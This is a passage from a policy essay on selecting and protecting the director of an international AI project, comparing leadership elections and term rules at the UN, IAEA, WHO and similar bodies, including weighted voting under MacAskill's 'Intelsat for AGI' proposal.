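| Lana Nusseibeh | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett | 8 | 5 | 2 |
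| Rafael Grossi | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had the widest support, but Nusseibeh was closest to avoiding a veto. Nusseibeh still needed both one more vote to reach nine and the consent of the permanent member that objected. If the Security Council had used a two-thirds rule without vetoes, Grynspan's 11 votes would have been one more than necessary, assuming governments voted the same way.

Removing weak candidates would probably not have solved this. *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026) reports that after the ninth poll the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, asked candidates without enough support to step aside. When a candidate withdraws at the IAEA, their supporters can vote for somebody else, but members of the Security Council can already encourage several candidates at once, so a withdrawal would free few votes. It could help if a permanent member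 was holding out for the person who left, but that government could still object to the other candidates.

By 8 December there was still no successor. *Come January, Will the UN Remain Virtually Headless?* (Deen, 2026) described diplomats discussing whether Guterres or his deputy, Amina Mohammed, might serve in the interim. The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if a term ends before the Security Council has agreed on a successor. The spokesperson for the General Assembly's president declined to discuss hypothetical outcomes. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, told The Straits Times that the organisation would keep running for a while without a Secretary-General, but that nobody could make senior appointments or handle the budget.

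A late decision is still possible, as in 1971, when the Security Council agreed on Kurt Waldheim as UN Secretary-General on 21 December, with ten days to spare. But a government faces few consequences for using its veto, especially when the ballot is secret, and a government that wants the UN to do less may not mind a period without a strong leader. An AI project could have the same problem if one member also had leading AI companies at home, because that member would lose less than the others if the project stalled.

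Richard Gowan, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, called the UN's method irrational but also defended it, arguing that a messy process may be necessary to get a leader whom the great powers will listen to. The same argument applies to an AI project with much of its computing power in one country. A director whom that country's government refused to deal with would have trouble running the project, whatever the result of the vote.

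### When votes depend on investment

MacAskill's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would come close to giving the United States such a veto through its share of the votes. According to his note for Forethought, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have no votes.

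Most decisions need a simple majority of the vote share. The proposal requires a larger majority for several major decisions, but not for appointing or dismissing a director. If the founders created the post and changed nothing else, the United States could therefore appoint or dismiss a director against the wishes of every other member, and the other members could do neither without US support.

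MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not join otherwise, and because a US majority would make decisions faster. But he also wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. If the United States could remove the director at will, the director would have a strong reason to follow its preferences on everything the treaty left to management. Releasing a model would still need wider consent, but the director would prepare that decision and choose what information the other governments received.

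The founders could list the director's appointment and dismissal as major decisions, but the proposal gives two different rules for such decisions. Its summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share.

How much protection the draft treaty's version gives depends on how much of the equity carries votes. The 23% for sale carries none while it is unsold or in the hands of companies. It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% would vote, since the draft ties votes to equity but mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. If the council counts only equity that carries votes, the American share could be any of the following:

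| Who votes besides the nine founders | Share of all equity that votes | US share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Countries holding both the reserved 10% and the full 23% | 100% | 52% |
| Countries holding the full 23%, but not the reserved 10% | 90% | 57.8% |
| Countries holding the reserved 10% only | 77% | 67.5% |
| Nobody | 67% | 77.6% |

In the last two cases the United States alone has two thirds of the vote, so listing the appointment as a major decision would not restrain it. This happens whenever 78% or less of the equity carries votes. It is most likely at the start, because the project would sell the 23% in stages, and the council would presumably choose its first director before many other countries had bought in.

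Requiring two thirds of all equity, including the part without votes, would instead make appointments too easy to block. If the founders were the only voters, their combined 67% would barely exceed the threshold, so any founder with more than a third of one percent of the equity could block an appointment.

The summary's version is much better for choosing a director. The United States would need five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block its candidate. It would keep its own veto, because the other members could not reach two thirds of the votes without it. The treaty would still have to specify which equity counts.

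Weighted votes also make a secret ballot difficult. If countries hold all the equity, the other members have at most 48% between them, so any published total of 52% or more in favour reveals that the United States voted yes. The council could hide this by announcing only whether a candidate had passed, but governments would then know less about how close they were to agreement.

### Ways out of a deadlock

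A government deciding whether to compromise compares the candidate on offer with what will happen if nobody wins. If it would rather have no winner, it has a reason to stall. Every remedy for deadlock changes what happens if nobody wins, so it also affects which governments gain by waiting.

Under the IAEA's elimination rule, states gain little by holding out while several candidates remain, since each ballot removes one. Holding out becomes attractive once only two are left. If four of the nine states dislike both finalists, they can block each in turn and force the council to reopen nominations. Elimination also encourages tactical voting, because a government can support a weak candidate for a round to knock out a stronger rival. It would help to start with a yes-or-no vote on every candidate, so that the council does not overlook one whom most members find acceptable, and to publish the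 vote counts.

A falling threshold puts pressure on the minority instead. The charter could require two thirds of all members for the first few ballots and a simple majority after that. The four states opposing a candidate would have a reason to negotiate early, knowing they were going to lose, but the five in favour would have a reason to wait. On a board of 35, the requirement could fall gradually from 24 votes to 18, and Amano would have won in March 2009 after the smallest reduction. With nine members, the only step is from six votes to five, so the rule amounts to a simple majority with a delay. It also would not have helped Grynspan, who already had more than the nine votes she needed.

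The charter could also set a deadline after which a named acting director takes over. This prevents a vacancy, but the acting director's supporters then gain from a deadlock, as Feruta's could have in 2019. The UN's experience in 1961 was more encouraging. Prokerala's *UN may need contingency plan* describes the Security Council's search for a successor after Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash. According to press reports at the time, France opposed U Thant of Burma but accepted him as acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term. A year later France dropped its objection, and the Security Council recommended him for a full term, backdated to 1961. The temporary appointment gave France time to change its mind, and it also gave U Thant a year's experience in the job that no rival had.

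Barring the acting director from the permanent post would remove that advantage and any personal reason to prolong the deadlock. Some governments might still stall because they preferred a weak caretaker to a strong director. The charter could discourage this by letting the acting director halt a training run but not start a larger one, so that the delay would hurt every member.

Extending the incumbent's term causes the least disruption. An AI project's director would already have a security clearance and know the current training runs. But an extension rewards the incumbent's supporters for rejecting everyone else. In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, and the United States threatened to veto any alternative. The General Assembly bypassed the Security Council and extended Lie's term by three years, as the United States wanted. An incumbent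 can also refuse an extension, and Guterres has said he will not stay on as caretaker. If a charter allows an extension at all, it should probably allow only one, lasting a month or two.

The best arrangement for the council of nine is probably to begin voting several months before the term ends and keep the threshold at six votes. If nobody has won by the last day, an acting director who cannot be a candidate would take over. If there is still no director three months later, letting a simple majority of five states decide seems better than leaving the acting director in charge indefinitely, even though five states might just wait for that date. Moving to a simple majority would not work with MacAskill's weighted votes, because the United States would hold a majority on its own and could get its candidate appointed by stalling. The final ballot would have to give each founder one vote, and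 the United States might well refuse to sign a treaty containing that rule.

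## Opening the election to all member states

CERN, the IAEA and the UN Security Council all leave the choice of a director to a few dozen governments at most. WHO did the same until 2017, when it let all 194 of its member states choose between several candidates for the first time, after a long public campaign. It is now partway through a second election of this kind.

### One name from the Executive Board

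Under WHO's constitution, the World Health Assembly appoints the director "on the nomination of the Board". For decades the Executive Board nominated one person, whom the Assembly could only accept or reject. It always accepted, according to Global Health Platform's *WHO DG Election*, in which Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, explains the process. A candidate could therefore win with 18 votes on the 34-member Board.

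A group that small is easier to influence. In January 1993 the Board, which then had 31 members, renominated the sitting director, Hiroshi Nakajima of Japan, by 18 votes to 13. The United States, Britain and most European countries had backed his Algerian challenger. Sheridan (1993), in *World health chief faces fraud inquiry*, reported that three Board members who voted for Nakajima had received WHO contracts worth $130,000, $40,000 and $21,000. If those three had voted for the challenger, Nakajima would have lost by 16 votes to 15.

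Nakajima's spokesmen denied that anything was wrong with his campaign. External auditors counted 65 contracts in the six months before the vote, three times the number for 1991, but did not link any of them directly to him, according to India Environment Portal's *The battle is won, but who won the war?* (1993). The contracts may not have changed any votes.

The Assembly confirmed Nakajima that May by 93 votes to 58. Under the present rules, a single nominee needs two thirds of the votes cast. That would have been 101 of the 151 votes, so Nakajima would have lost.

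### The compromise of 2012

The pressure for reform came mainly from a dispute over directors' home regions. WHO divides its members into six regions, and every director up to 2012 had come from one of three. From 2006, some regional groups demanded that the post rotate among all six. Others opposed this because rotation would exclude most of the world's candidates from each election.

Intellectual Property Watch's *New Rules Eyed For Election Of WHO Director General* (2011) reported that the Board debated this in January 2011. The European Union opposed making rotation a formal rule. Burundi's delegate remarked that if merit decided the matter, one might think only certain regions produced it. The Board then set up a working group open to all members.

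The result was resolution WHA65.15, which the Assembly adopted in May 2012. It told the Board to pay "due regard" to geography and to nominate three candidates instead of one, except in unusual circumstances. This gave the developing countries that wanted rotation a real vote in an Assembly where they are the majority, though not a guaranteed turn. The change did not require a constitutional amendment because the constitution does not specify how many people the Board nominates.

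The resolution also lists nine criteria for candidates, which WHO's *Post of Director-General* (2021) reproduces. They include a strong technical background in health, extensive international experience, competence in managing an organisation, good health and skill in at least one working language. Most are too vague to exclude many people. The Board screens candidates against the criteria before it votes. How strictly it does so may become clear in January 2027, because one of the current candidates, Budi Gunadi Sadikin of Indonesia, is a health minister who spent much of his earlier career in banking.

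In 2013 the Assembly added a forum where candidates answer governments' questions, a standard CV of at most 3,500 words, and a code of conduct for campaigns. No other international organisation had a code that WHO could copy. According to *Resolutions of the World Health Organization on the Election of the Director-General* (2013), WHO staff drew instead on national electoral codes and on the ethics rules of FIFA and the International Olympic Committee.

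### The election of 2017

Six people stood in the first election under the new rules. The Board cut the field to five on 24 January 2017 and to three the next day. In the second vote, each of the Board's 34 members named three people, and a candidate needed 18 votes to go through. Ravelo (2017), in *And the top 3 WHO director-general candidates are*, reported 30 votes for Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former Ethiopian health minister, 28 for Sania Nishtar, a Pakistani cardiologist, and 18 for David Nabarro, a British doctor and UN official. Before the other member states could vote, the Board had eliminated Philippe Douste-Blazy of France, whom many observers had expected to go through, and Flavia Bustreo of Italy, who had come second the day before.

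The Assembly voted on 23 May. Under its rules, a candidate needs two thirds of the votes cast to win in either of the first two ballots, and the last-placed candidate drops out after the first. In the third ballot, a candidate needs a majority of all member states, or 98 of 194. If no candidate reaches that, a majority of those voting is enough. WHO did not publish the counts, so the Assembly figures below come from unofficial tallies in Devex's *The next WHO director-general is Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus*.

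| Ballot | Tedros | Nabarro | Nishtar | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, three names per member | 30 | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| Assembly, first | 95 | 52 | 38 | 124 |
| Assembly, second | 121 | 62 | out | 122 |
| Assembly, third | 133 | 50 | out | 98 |

Tedros fell one vote short of a two-thirds majority in the second ballot, much as Amano had at the IAEA in 2009. But the 62 governments that preferred Nabarro could not block him by holding out, because he already had more than the 98 votes he would need in the third. WHO's lower threshold for the third ballot prevented the kind of deadlock that has delayed the choice of a UN Secretary-General.

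Most of the Board named Nishtar as one of their three choices, but she came last in the Assembly, where each government could name only one person. She may have been acceptable to many governments but the first choice of few. The comparison is rough, because the Board and the Assembly have different members.

The reform may not have changed who won. Tedros led both of the Board's votes in January, so the Board might well have nominated him under the old rule. But the candidates would have campaigned differently if they had needed only the Board's support, and one election is little evidence either way.

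### The uncontested reappointment of 2022

Several governments proposed Tedros for a second term, and nobody proposed anyone else. In January 2022 all 31 Board members present voted to nominate him, with three absent, according to Taipei Times (2022). That May the Assembly reappointed him, reportedly with 155 of the 160 votes cast (UN News, 2022).

WHO holds no candidates' forums when only one person is standing. When Tedros stood unopposed for re-election, the Board could still interview him for up to an hour, but the wider membership lost its main chance to question him about his almost five years in office. An AI project should hold a forum for all member states even if the sitting director is the only candidate.

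### The election of 2026–27

Tedros cannot stand again, because WHO limits directors to two terms. The organisation invited nominations on 24 April 2026, and governments had until 24 September to send in names under seal. WHO (2026) announced seven candidates on 29 October. KEI's *WHO Director-General elections* (2026) lists them with the states that proposed them:

| Candidate | Proposed by | Does that state have a seat on the Board? |
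|---|---|---|
| Hanan Mohammed Al-Kuwari | Qatar | No |
| Hanan Balkhy | Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Hans Kluge | Belgium | No |
| María Neira | Spain | Yes |
| Budi Gunadi Sadikin | Indonesia | No |
| Li Song | China | Yes |
| Gevorg Tamamyan | Botswana | No |

The seats matter because the Board will meet from 25 January to 2 February 2027 to cut the field to at most five candidates, and then to three. Since the reform, the Board can no longer pick the winner, but it can still eliminate candidates, and three of the seven sponsors can vote for their own candidate at that stage. The Assembly will choose among the finalists in May, and the new director will take office on 16 August, almost 16 months after the call for nominations.

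The first candidates' forum took place in Geneva on 18 and 19 November. Each candidate had an hour, beginning with a ten-minute presentation. The chair drew lots to decide which governments could ask questions, which made it harder for a candidate's allies to fill the time with easy ones. Patnaik (2026) noted in *The Political Economy of the DG Election at the World Health Organization* that WHO webcast the sessions and that some people called them "theatre", since the forum decides nothing. A second forum, with more debate between the candidates, should follow on 15 March 2027, after the Board has chosen the finalists.

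Critics have focused on the code of conduct, a political understanding with no legal force. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *WHO Sets Out Timetable and Ethical Guardrails for Election of New Director-General*, pointed out that nobody audits what candidates report about their spending. The code recommends "limited" travel without setting a limit. Under the code, governments with a candidate should also disclose the aid they have given other members in the previous two years, a sensible but equally unenforceable rule.

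Compliance has been poor so far. In *Four Of Seven WHO Director-General Contenders Have Yet To Disclose Campaign Financing*, Sassmannshausen (2026) found on 26 November that WHO had received spending reports for only two of the seven candidates. Tamamyan had given his budget to the news site but not to WHO.

### Evidence for the benefits and costs

The new process exposed candidates to more scrutiny. Anyone could watch them answer governments' questions in November, whereas under the old rule a winner needed to persuade only the Board. In 2017 *The Lancet*'s editors credited the new process with making the candidates' qualities more transparent, according to KFF's *Editorial Discusses Campaign For Next WHO Director General*.

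Some of the scrutiny in 2017 came late and from interested parties. Shortly before the vote, an adviser to Nabarro accused Tedros of playing down cholera outbreaks when he was health minister. Tedros called the accusation a smear, and Nabarro said he had not authorised it. A former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defended Tedros, saying many countries reported cholera in the same way. *What we know as WHO heads into historic election* (Ravelo, 2017) covered the exchange four days before the ballot, when governments had little time left to establish the facts. A closed process might have missed the accusation, but an investigator working for the Board could have examined it months earlier.

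It is harder to show that the reform made the director more legitimate. Many more governments now take part, and 186 voted in 2017, but nobody seems to have tested whether they accept the director's decisions more readily as a result. A broad vote also does not ensure that the members an organisation most needs will stay. The United States, long WHO's largest donor, announced its withdrawal in January 2025, for reasons that had little to do with how WHO elects its director.

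Candidates make promises to the states that vote. At the November forum, Sadikin offered small island states a dedicated team, remote robotics and fast access to emergency bank funds (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *As WHO Director-General Forum Closes, Contenders Pitch Banks, Science And Discipline*). These promises are ordinary politics, and every other government could hear them. Private deals for jobs or money would be worse, but there is little evidence of them in the open elections. Nishtar said in 2017 that she was making no deals, which suggests she thought deals were common but does not identify any.

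The most detailed allegations of favours to voters date from 1993, under the closed system. That makes sense, since buying a few votes helps a candidate much less when winning takes a majority of the Assembly (more than 90 votes in 2017) than when it takes only 18 Board members.

Little evidence supports the claim that open campaigns are expensive. Belgium reported spending about $29,900 on Kluge's campaign between August and 11 November 2026, and Spain reported €14,510 for Neira's. These sums may leave out most of the real cost, such as diplomats' time, and candidates who have not reported their spending may be spending far more. In 2017 the British government paid for all of Nabarro's campaign outside official WHO events and had foreign ministry staff handle his communications. WHO slightly reduces the inequality between candidates by giving each one an economy-class ticket and a daily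 allowance for the forums.

Serving officials have an obvious advantage, though the best evidence for it is also old. Sheridan found that Nakajima spent only 38 days in Geneva between 15 March and 31 December 1992, and travelled widely, often first class. In the current race, Balkhy and Kluge are both WHO regional directors, whom member states elect to run the organisation's work in one part of the world. WHO used to let regional directors stay in office while they campaigned, although other staff had to take leave. Tedros ended this exemption in July 2026, according to *WHO Regional Directors Running for Director-General Must Take Leave for Campaign* (Sassmannshausen, 2026).

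The leave normally starts when WHO publishes the candidate's name, so a government could delay its announcement while its candidate kept travelling at WHO's expense. WHO has reserved the right to impose leave earlier. The code also has a weakness if a director runs for a second term against a member of staff, because it puts staff accused of campaign violations under the director's authority.

### Using the method in an AI project

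Every member state already has a vote in the council of nine, so WHO's main reform would change nothing there. But if a search committee sent the council a single candidate, the nine governments could only accept or reject that person, as WHO's Assembly could before 2012. The charter should therefore require at least three names whenever three people are qualified. It should also let the council add an applicant the committee left out, which WHO's Assembly cannot do.

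If the project grew, its member governments would have to reconsider who votes on the director. In MacAskill's plan, countries with 1% of the investment or less would have no seat on the board. Giving each of them an equal vote on the director would let many small investors outvote the larger ones, so the founders would probably refuse. Weighting their votes by investment would give them almost no influence. A more realistic offer is to let them question the finalists and send their views to the council before it votes.

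Candidates can have public hearings even if the project's work is secret, but the secrecy limits what they can discuss. A candidate could explain in public when they would stop a training run, what they would report to the members, and how they would respond if one government asked for early access to a model. Delegates who have security clearance would need to ask about the security of the weights or the abilities of unreleased models in a closed session. Only the finalists should have to appear in public, so that the other applications stay confidential.

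Private promises would be a bigger danger than at WHO, because a candidate who needs six votes out of nine has a strong reason to offer a hesitant government a data centre, a senior post or privileged access to models. Candidates should have to tell all nine governments about any commitment they have made to one of them, and the director's contract should void any undisclosed commitments.

The project could avoid most of the cost and delay of WHO's campaign. Nine delegations can hear three finalists at headquarters in a few days, and the project can pay for travel, so no candidate needs to tour the capitals.

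## Choosing the length of the term and whether it can be renewed

The length of a director's term determines when the member states can next replace the director without dismissing anyone. The founders can allow a single term, one renewal, or as many renewals as the council likes, and existing organizations use all three rules. The table includes the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, and ITER, the international fusion-energy project under construction in southern France.

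| Director | Length of term | Renewal | Longest possible time in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC Prosecutor | Nine years, unless members choose a shorter term at the election | None | Nine years |
| ECB president | Eight years | None | Eight years |
| ITER | Five years | Once, for up to five years | Ten years |
| WHO | Five years | Once | Ten years |
| CERN | The council decides; recently five years | The council decides | No fixed limit |
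| UN | Five years | Yes | No formal limit |
| IAEA | Four years | Yes | No limit |

The two officials with long single terms, the ICC prosecutor and the ECB president, may have to displease governments, for example by charging a head of state or raising interest rates before an election. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the ICC, gives deputy prosecutors the same nine-year term. The treaty text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives all six members of the ECB's executive board, including the president, eight-year terms.

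Some of these rules are much easier to change than others. CERN's convention requires only "a defined period", so its council could give Gianotti a second term in 2019 and offer her successor a single one. The UN Charter sets no term for the Secretary-General. The five-year term comes from a 1946 General Assembly resolution, which left the Assembly and the Security Council free to change the term later, according to Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026). No Secretary-General has served more than two terms, as IISD's *Two More UN Secretary-General Candidates Face Member States* notes, but only custom prevents a third.

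### What renewal does to a director's incentives

A director who wants another term has a reason not to offend any government that could block it. The voting rule determines how strong that reason is. At the UN, a single permanent member can block a renewal. At the IAEA, 12 of the 35 board members can block one, and in the council of nine, four could. Under MacAskill's weighted votes, the United States could block a renewal by itself, so a director hoping for a second term would depend on the United States even more than a Secretary-General does.

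In PassBlue's *‘He Is Who He Is’* (2020), Yasuhiro Ueki, a former UN deputy spokesman, gave the conventional advice that a Secretary-General who hopes for a second term must not make an enemy of the permanent members during the first. António Guterres seems to have followed it. World Politics Review's *A Bold Second-Term Agenda Is Still Guterres’ Best Bet* credited him with not offending Washington or Beijing, and reported that Western officials hoped he would speak more freely about human rights once reappointed.

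He was less cautious in his second term. On 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before leaving office, he said publicly that Russia and the United States were both involved in a war or "semi-war" with violations of international law, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026). That fits the theory, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began two months into his second term, and any Secretary-General would then have struggled to stay on good terms with everyone.

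The argument for renewal is that a director who cannot be reappointed has less reason to listen to the council. In the last year of a single term, the council has almost nothing to offer the director and can threaten only dismissal. A single term also forces the organisation to give up a good director. If the founders make the term longer to compensate, a bad director has more time to do damage.

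In *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, Conconi and Sahuguet model two countries or organisations in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each gains in the short run by cheating but both do better if they keep cooperating. The officials who run them serve limited, overlapping terms. An official in a final term will have left office by the time the other side retaliates, so the threat of retaliation is no longer a deterrent. In the model, full cooperation lasts only if officials can be reappointed. But Conconi and Sahuguet also find that if reappointment depends heavily on recent performance, officials may collude to win it, and term limits may then help.

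### Evidence from courts and elected governments

Statistical research on international chief executives has not settled this argument. In *Measuring the Influence of Executive Heads in International Organizations*, Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa (2022) compiled the rules of 18 general-purpose organisations from 1980 to 2015 and the careers of 128 of their heads. They coded 11 organisations as allowing reappointment throughout the period, one for part of it and six not at all. The average term ranged from 18 months to five years. Some of the coding looks doubtful, because it lists the European Commission as forbidding reappointment even though José Manuel Barroso served two terms as its president. The study compares organisations with more and less democratic members, and does not test whether directors behave differently when they can be reappointed.

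The closest evidence comes from judges on the European Court of Human Rights. The court has one judge from each member state, who always sits on cases against that state. Until 2010, judges could serve again if their government renominated them, which gave them a reason to favour it. A reform that year ended reappointment, even for judges already on the court. Stiansen (2021), in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, used this change to separate the effect of the rule from the possibility that governments pick loyal judges. He found that judges favoured their own state significantly less once they could no longer be reappointed. The reform also lengthened terms from six years to nine, which may have contributed.

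Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, studied the same reform through the separate opinions that judges attach to rulings. Judges wrote more separate opinions after the reform, and more of these opinions criticised the judge's own state and fewer defended it.

Research on elected politicians points the other way. The *Report on Term-Limits* quotes a study that compared American governors who had served equally long, some of whom could run again and some of whom could not. Those who could run again had more incentive to work hard for voters, and they performed better. The study also found that governors in later terms tended to be more competent, partly because voters had already removed some of the weaker ones. Shi similarly found, in *Electoral incentive dynamics, leaders' capability, and economic performance*, that in democracies with term limits,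 able national leaders outperformed less able ones by a smaller margin in their last term.

These findings are compatible because judges are supposed to ignore the government that nominated them, while governors are supposed to work hard for the people who elected them. The director of an AI project would have to do both. Deciding whether a model is safe to release, or reporting a member's attempt to get early access, is closer to a judge's work. Getting a data centre built on time is closer to a governor's. If the council can monitor construction and spending reasonably well through ordinary reports, it has less need for the prospect of reappointment to keep the director working hard. It would be much harder to detect a director who softened a safety report to please one government, so the evidence from judges probably deserves more weight.

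A single term does not remove every reward that governments can offer. Stiansen points out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* that governments can still give loyal judges other posts afterwards. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly has also warned that states may keep some leverage over judges on non-renewable terms. Directors of international organisations also seek other posts. The IAEA says Grossi's current term runs until December 2027, and he could seek another, but he has spent 2026 campaigning to lead the UN instead.

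### The American campaign against ElBaradei

Mohamed ElBaradei, who had headed the IAEA since 1997, asked for a third term to begin in December 2005. The United States wanted him replaced and cited a non-binding recommendation by some UN members that nobody should lead a UN body for more than two terms. The IAEA had never followed such a rule, and ElBaradei's two predecessors, Sigvard Eklund and Hans Blix, had served for 20 and 16 years.

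Washington had other reasons to oppose ElBaradei. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he had reported that his inspectors found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and American inspectors later confirmed this. Some Western officials also thought him too soft on Iran. Pomper's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* cites a Washington Post report that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to force him out.

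To block ElBaradei, the United States needed 11 other board members to vote against him. It also needed a rival candidate, but several possible ones declined. A Western diplomat told Pomper that nobody would stand without support, which they could not win until they stood. When Washington formally declared its opposition in April 2005, the board put off its vote until June to avoid a confrontation, according to JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005). RFE/RL reported that no other board member backed the American effort.

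Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, met ElBaradei on 9 June, and the United States dropped its objection. The board reappointed him by consensus four days later (Pomper, *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*).

The possibility of reappointment did not stop ElBaradei from contradicting the United States over Iraq. He may have been unusually stubborn, but the voting rule also protected him, because the United States needed 11 allies to block his reappointment. In 1996 it had blocked a second term for the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, on its own, even though the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him.

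Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA* (2005) reported a Western diplomat's claim that the United States had backed ElBaradei's reappointment in exchange for what it hoped would be a tougher position on Iran. In September the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, about two days before the full membership approved his third term, according to JURIST's *IAEA chief approved for third term* (2005). The board made that decision, and ElBaradei had said months earlier that such decisions belonged to member states, so the case does not show that he changed his position to keep his job. But it shows that a government thought his reappointment was worth bargaining over. Limiting the director to a single term would have prevented that bargaining.

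Because of the dispute, ElBaradei also put off naming a new head of inspections. The incumbent repeatedly extended his stay while about six candidates waited.

A written limit of two terms would have avoided all this, but it would also have removed a director whom almost every member wanted to keep. It would at least have applied to every director. Because the recommendation was not binding, the United States could invoke it against a director it disliked, and the members could ignore it to keep him.

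### A single seven-year term at the UN

In 1990, two former UN officials, Brian Urquhart and Erskine Childers, proposed a single seven-year term for the Secretary-General so that the holder could make far-reaching plans without worrying about reappointment (Deen, 2025, *Is the UN Ready for a Non-Renewable 7-YearTerm for the Secretary-General?*). Ban Ki-moon, who served two terms, revived the idea before the Security Council in December 2025, saying it would free the office from the "subtle tyranny of reappointment" (Massoud, 2025, *Ban Ki-moon calls for single seven-year term for next UN chief*).

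Under this rule Boutros-Ghali would have stayed until the end of 1998 instead of 1996, and Guterres would have left at the end of 2023. The UN would also have avoided the deadlock of 1981, when Kurt Waldheim sought a third term. The Security Council voted 16 times on Waldheim and his Tanzanian rival without a result before its president persuaded both to step aside.

Critics doubt that a single term would give much protection. Global Issues' *A Single Seven Year Term for the UN Secretary General?* (2020) points out that reappointment gives governments leverage only in the first term, and that they have many other ways to apply pressure. Kofi Annan cautiously criticised the Iraq war in his second term, and by this account the US and British governments came close to forcing him out. His case also gives some support to a single term, since he may have felt able to criticise the war because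 he was not seeking reappointment.

Proposals to limit the UN Secretary-General to a single term have failed several times. A UN working group in the mid-1990s began with strong support for a limit of seven years, but dropped the idea as too controversial after the United States opposed Boutros-Ghali. In October 2016 Liechtenstein and Costa Rica wanted the General Assembly's resolution appointing Guterres to address a single term, but they met opposition and had only a week after the Security Council's recommendation to win support. In 2025 member states discussed new proposals on the length of the term, but according to Security Council Report, apparently none was acceptable to the five permanent members. They would lose influence under a single term and seem very unlikely to give it up. The founders of an AI project should therefore settle the question in the charter, before any government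 gets used to deciding whether a director may stay.

### How far ahead to choose a successor

Replacing a director can take a large fraction of the length of a term. Under the timetable in WHO (2026), almost 16 months will pass between the call for candidates and the handover, which is more than a quarter of a five-year term. CERN chose Thomson faster, but he then waited almost 14 months to take office.

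The table compares WHO's timetable with one of six months, the time the WTO allows for nominations, campaigning and a decision.

| Length of term | Share taken by a 16-month selection | Share taken by a six-month selection |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 67% | 25% |
| Three years | 44% | 17% |
| Five years | 27% | 10% |
| Seven years | 19% | 7% |
| Nine years | 15% | 6% |

Under WHO's timetable, an organisation whose director serves a two-year term would start searching for a successor eight months into that term. An organisation that wants short terms therefore needs a quick selection process first.

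AI also changes a great deal in 16 months. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of what models can do, and estimated in September 2026 that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. On that trend, it would rise by about 19 points between WHO's call and its handover, and by about 16 between Thomson's selection and his first day. A candidate's plans might go out of date in that time, though their judgement and honesty would not. Someone who had told the council which safeguards a model needed before release could become responsible for models far more capable than any they or the council had considered.

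After a successor is named, the outgoing director remains in charge until the handover. During this period, staff may save difficult decisions for the new director, or the outgoing director may hurry to commit the organisation to a training run that the successor would not have chosen.

A new director still needs some notice to leave another job, sell shares and choose senior staff. Annan had two weeks between his appointment on 17 December 1996 and taking office. The General Assembly then asked for appointments to be made at least a month ahead, and Ban and Guterres each had 11 weeks. For an AI project, two or three months between the vote and the handover should be enough if the candidate already has a security clearance.

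Starting a search early does not guarantee an early result. The current search for a Secretary-General formally opened 13 months before the term was due to begin and has taken nearly all of that time. "Given how early all this started, we shouldn't be here," Shamala Kandiah Thompson of Security Council Report said in a Reuters article republished by The Straits Times.

### Project stages, trial periods and staggered terms

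The founders could tie the director's term to stages of the project, such as building the data centres, training the first model and then deploying it. The stages need different skills, and the council would review the appointment when it had something concrete to judge. But big projects run late. ITER planned in 2016 to produce its first plasma in 2025, and its 2024 schedule has research operations starting in 2034. A director appointed until the machine worked would have gained about nine years in office from the delay. The director of an AI project might instead rush a training run to reach the next stage before a review. Any such term needs a final date, and someone other than the director should decide when a stage is complete.

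A short first term with a review would let the council correct a mistake early, but its effect depends on what happens if the members cannot agree. Suppose the nine governments appoint a director for two years and need six votes to extend the appointment by three. Any four can then end the appointment by withholding their votes, so the director will spend two years trying not to upset any group of four. If the appointment instead continues for the full five years unless six members vote to end it, a dissatisfied government needs five allies rather than three. This second rule amounts to a scheduled vote on early dismissal. It is safer for a director who has to refuse requests from member states, but four loyal governments could also keep a poor director in office.

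Staggering terms means that the director and the deputies leave at different times. The ECB staggered the terms of its executive board in 1998 by giving the first members terms of different lengths. In an AI project, a head of security whose term began halfway through the director's would already know the systems when a new director arrived, and would not owe the job to that director. But a new director might have to work for two years with a deputy they distrust. It would be reasonable to stagger only the posts that check the director's work, and let each new director choose the other deputies.

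The council's chair usually runs the selection. If the chair changes every year, a 16-month process will have at least two chairs, and the second may want to reopen what the first has settled. A six-month selection can fit within one chair's year, and the charter should set the dates so that it does. The charter should also bar the chair from organising the selection if a candidate comes from the chair's own country.

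For the council of nine, a single five-year term with a review after two years seems the best compromise, provided that it takes six votes to end the appointment at the review. Nine years would be too long in a field that changes this fast, and a renewable term would invite the bargaining that surrounded ElBaradei. If the founders adopted weighted votes, ending the appointment at the review would also need the agreement of six founding members, because otherwise the United States might be able to end the term alone.

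## Protecting the director from pressure by governments

A ban on reappointment removes one means of influencing a director, but governments have others they can use at any point in the term. They can arrest the director, withhold money, refuse a visa or hint at a good job later. Charters try to prevent such pressure mainly with a duty of loyalty to the organisation and immunity from national courts. Both protect directors least against their own governments, which usually have the most power over them.

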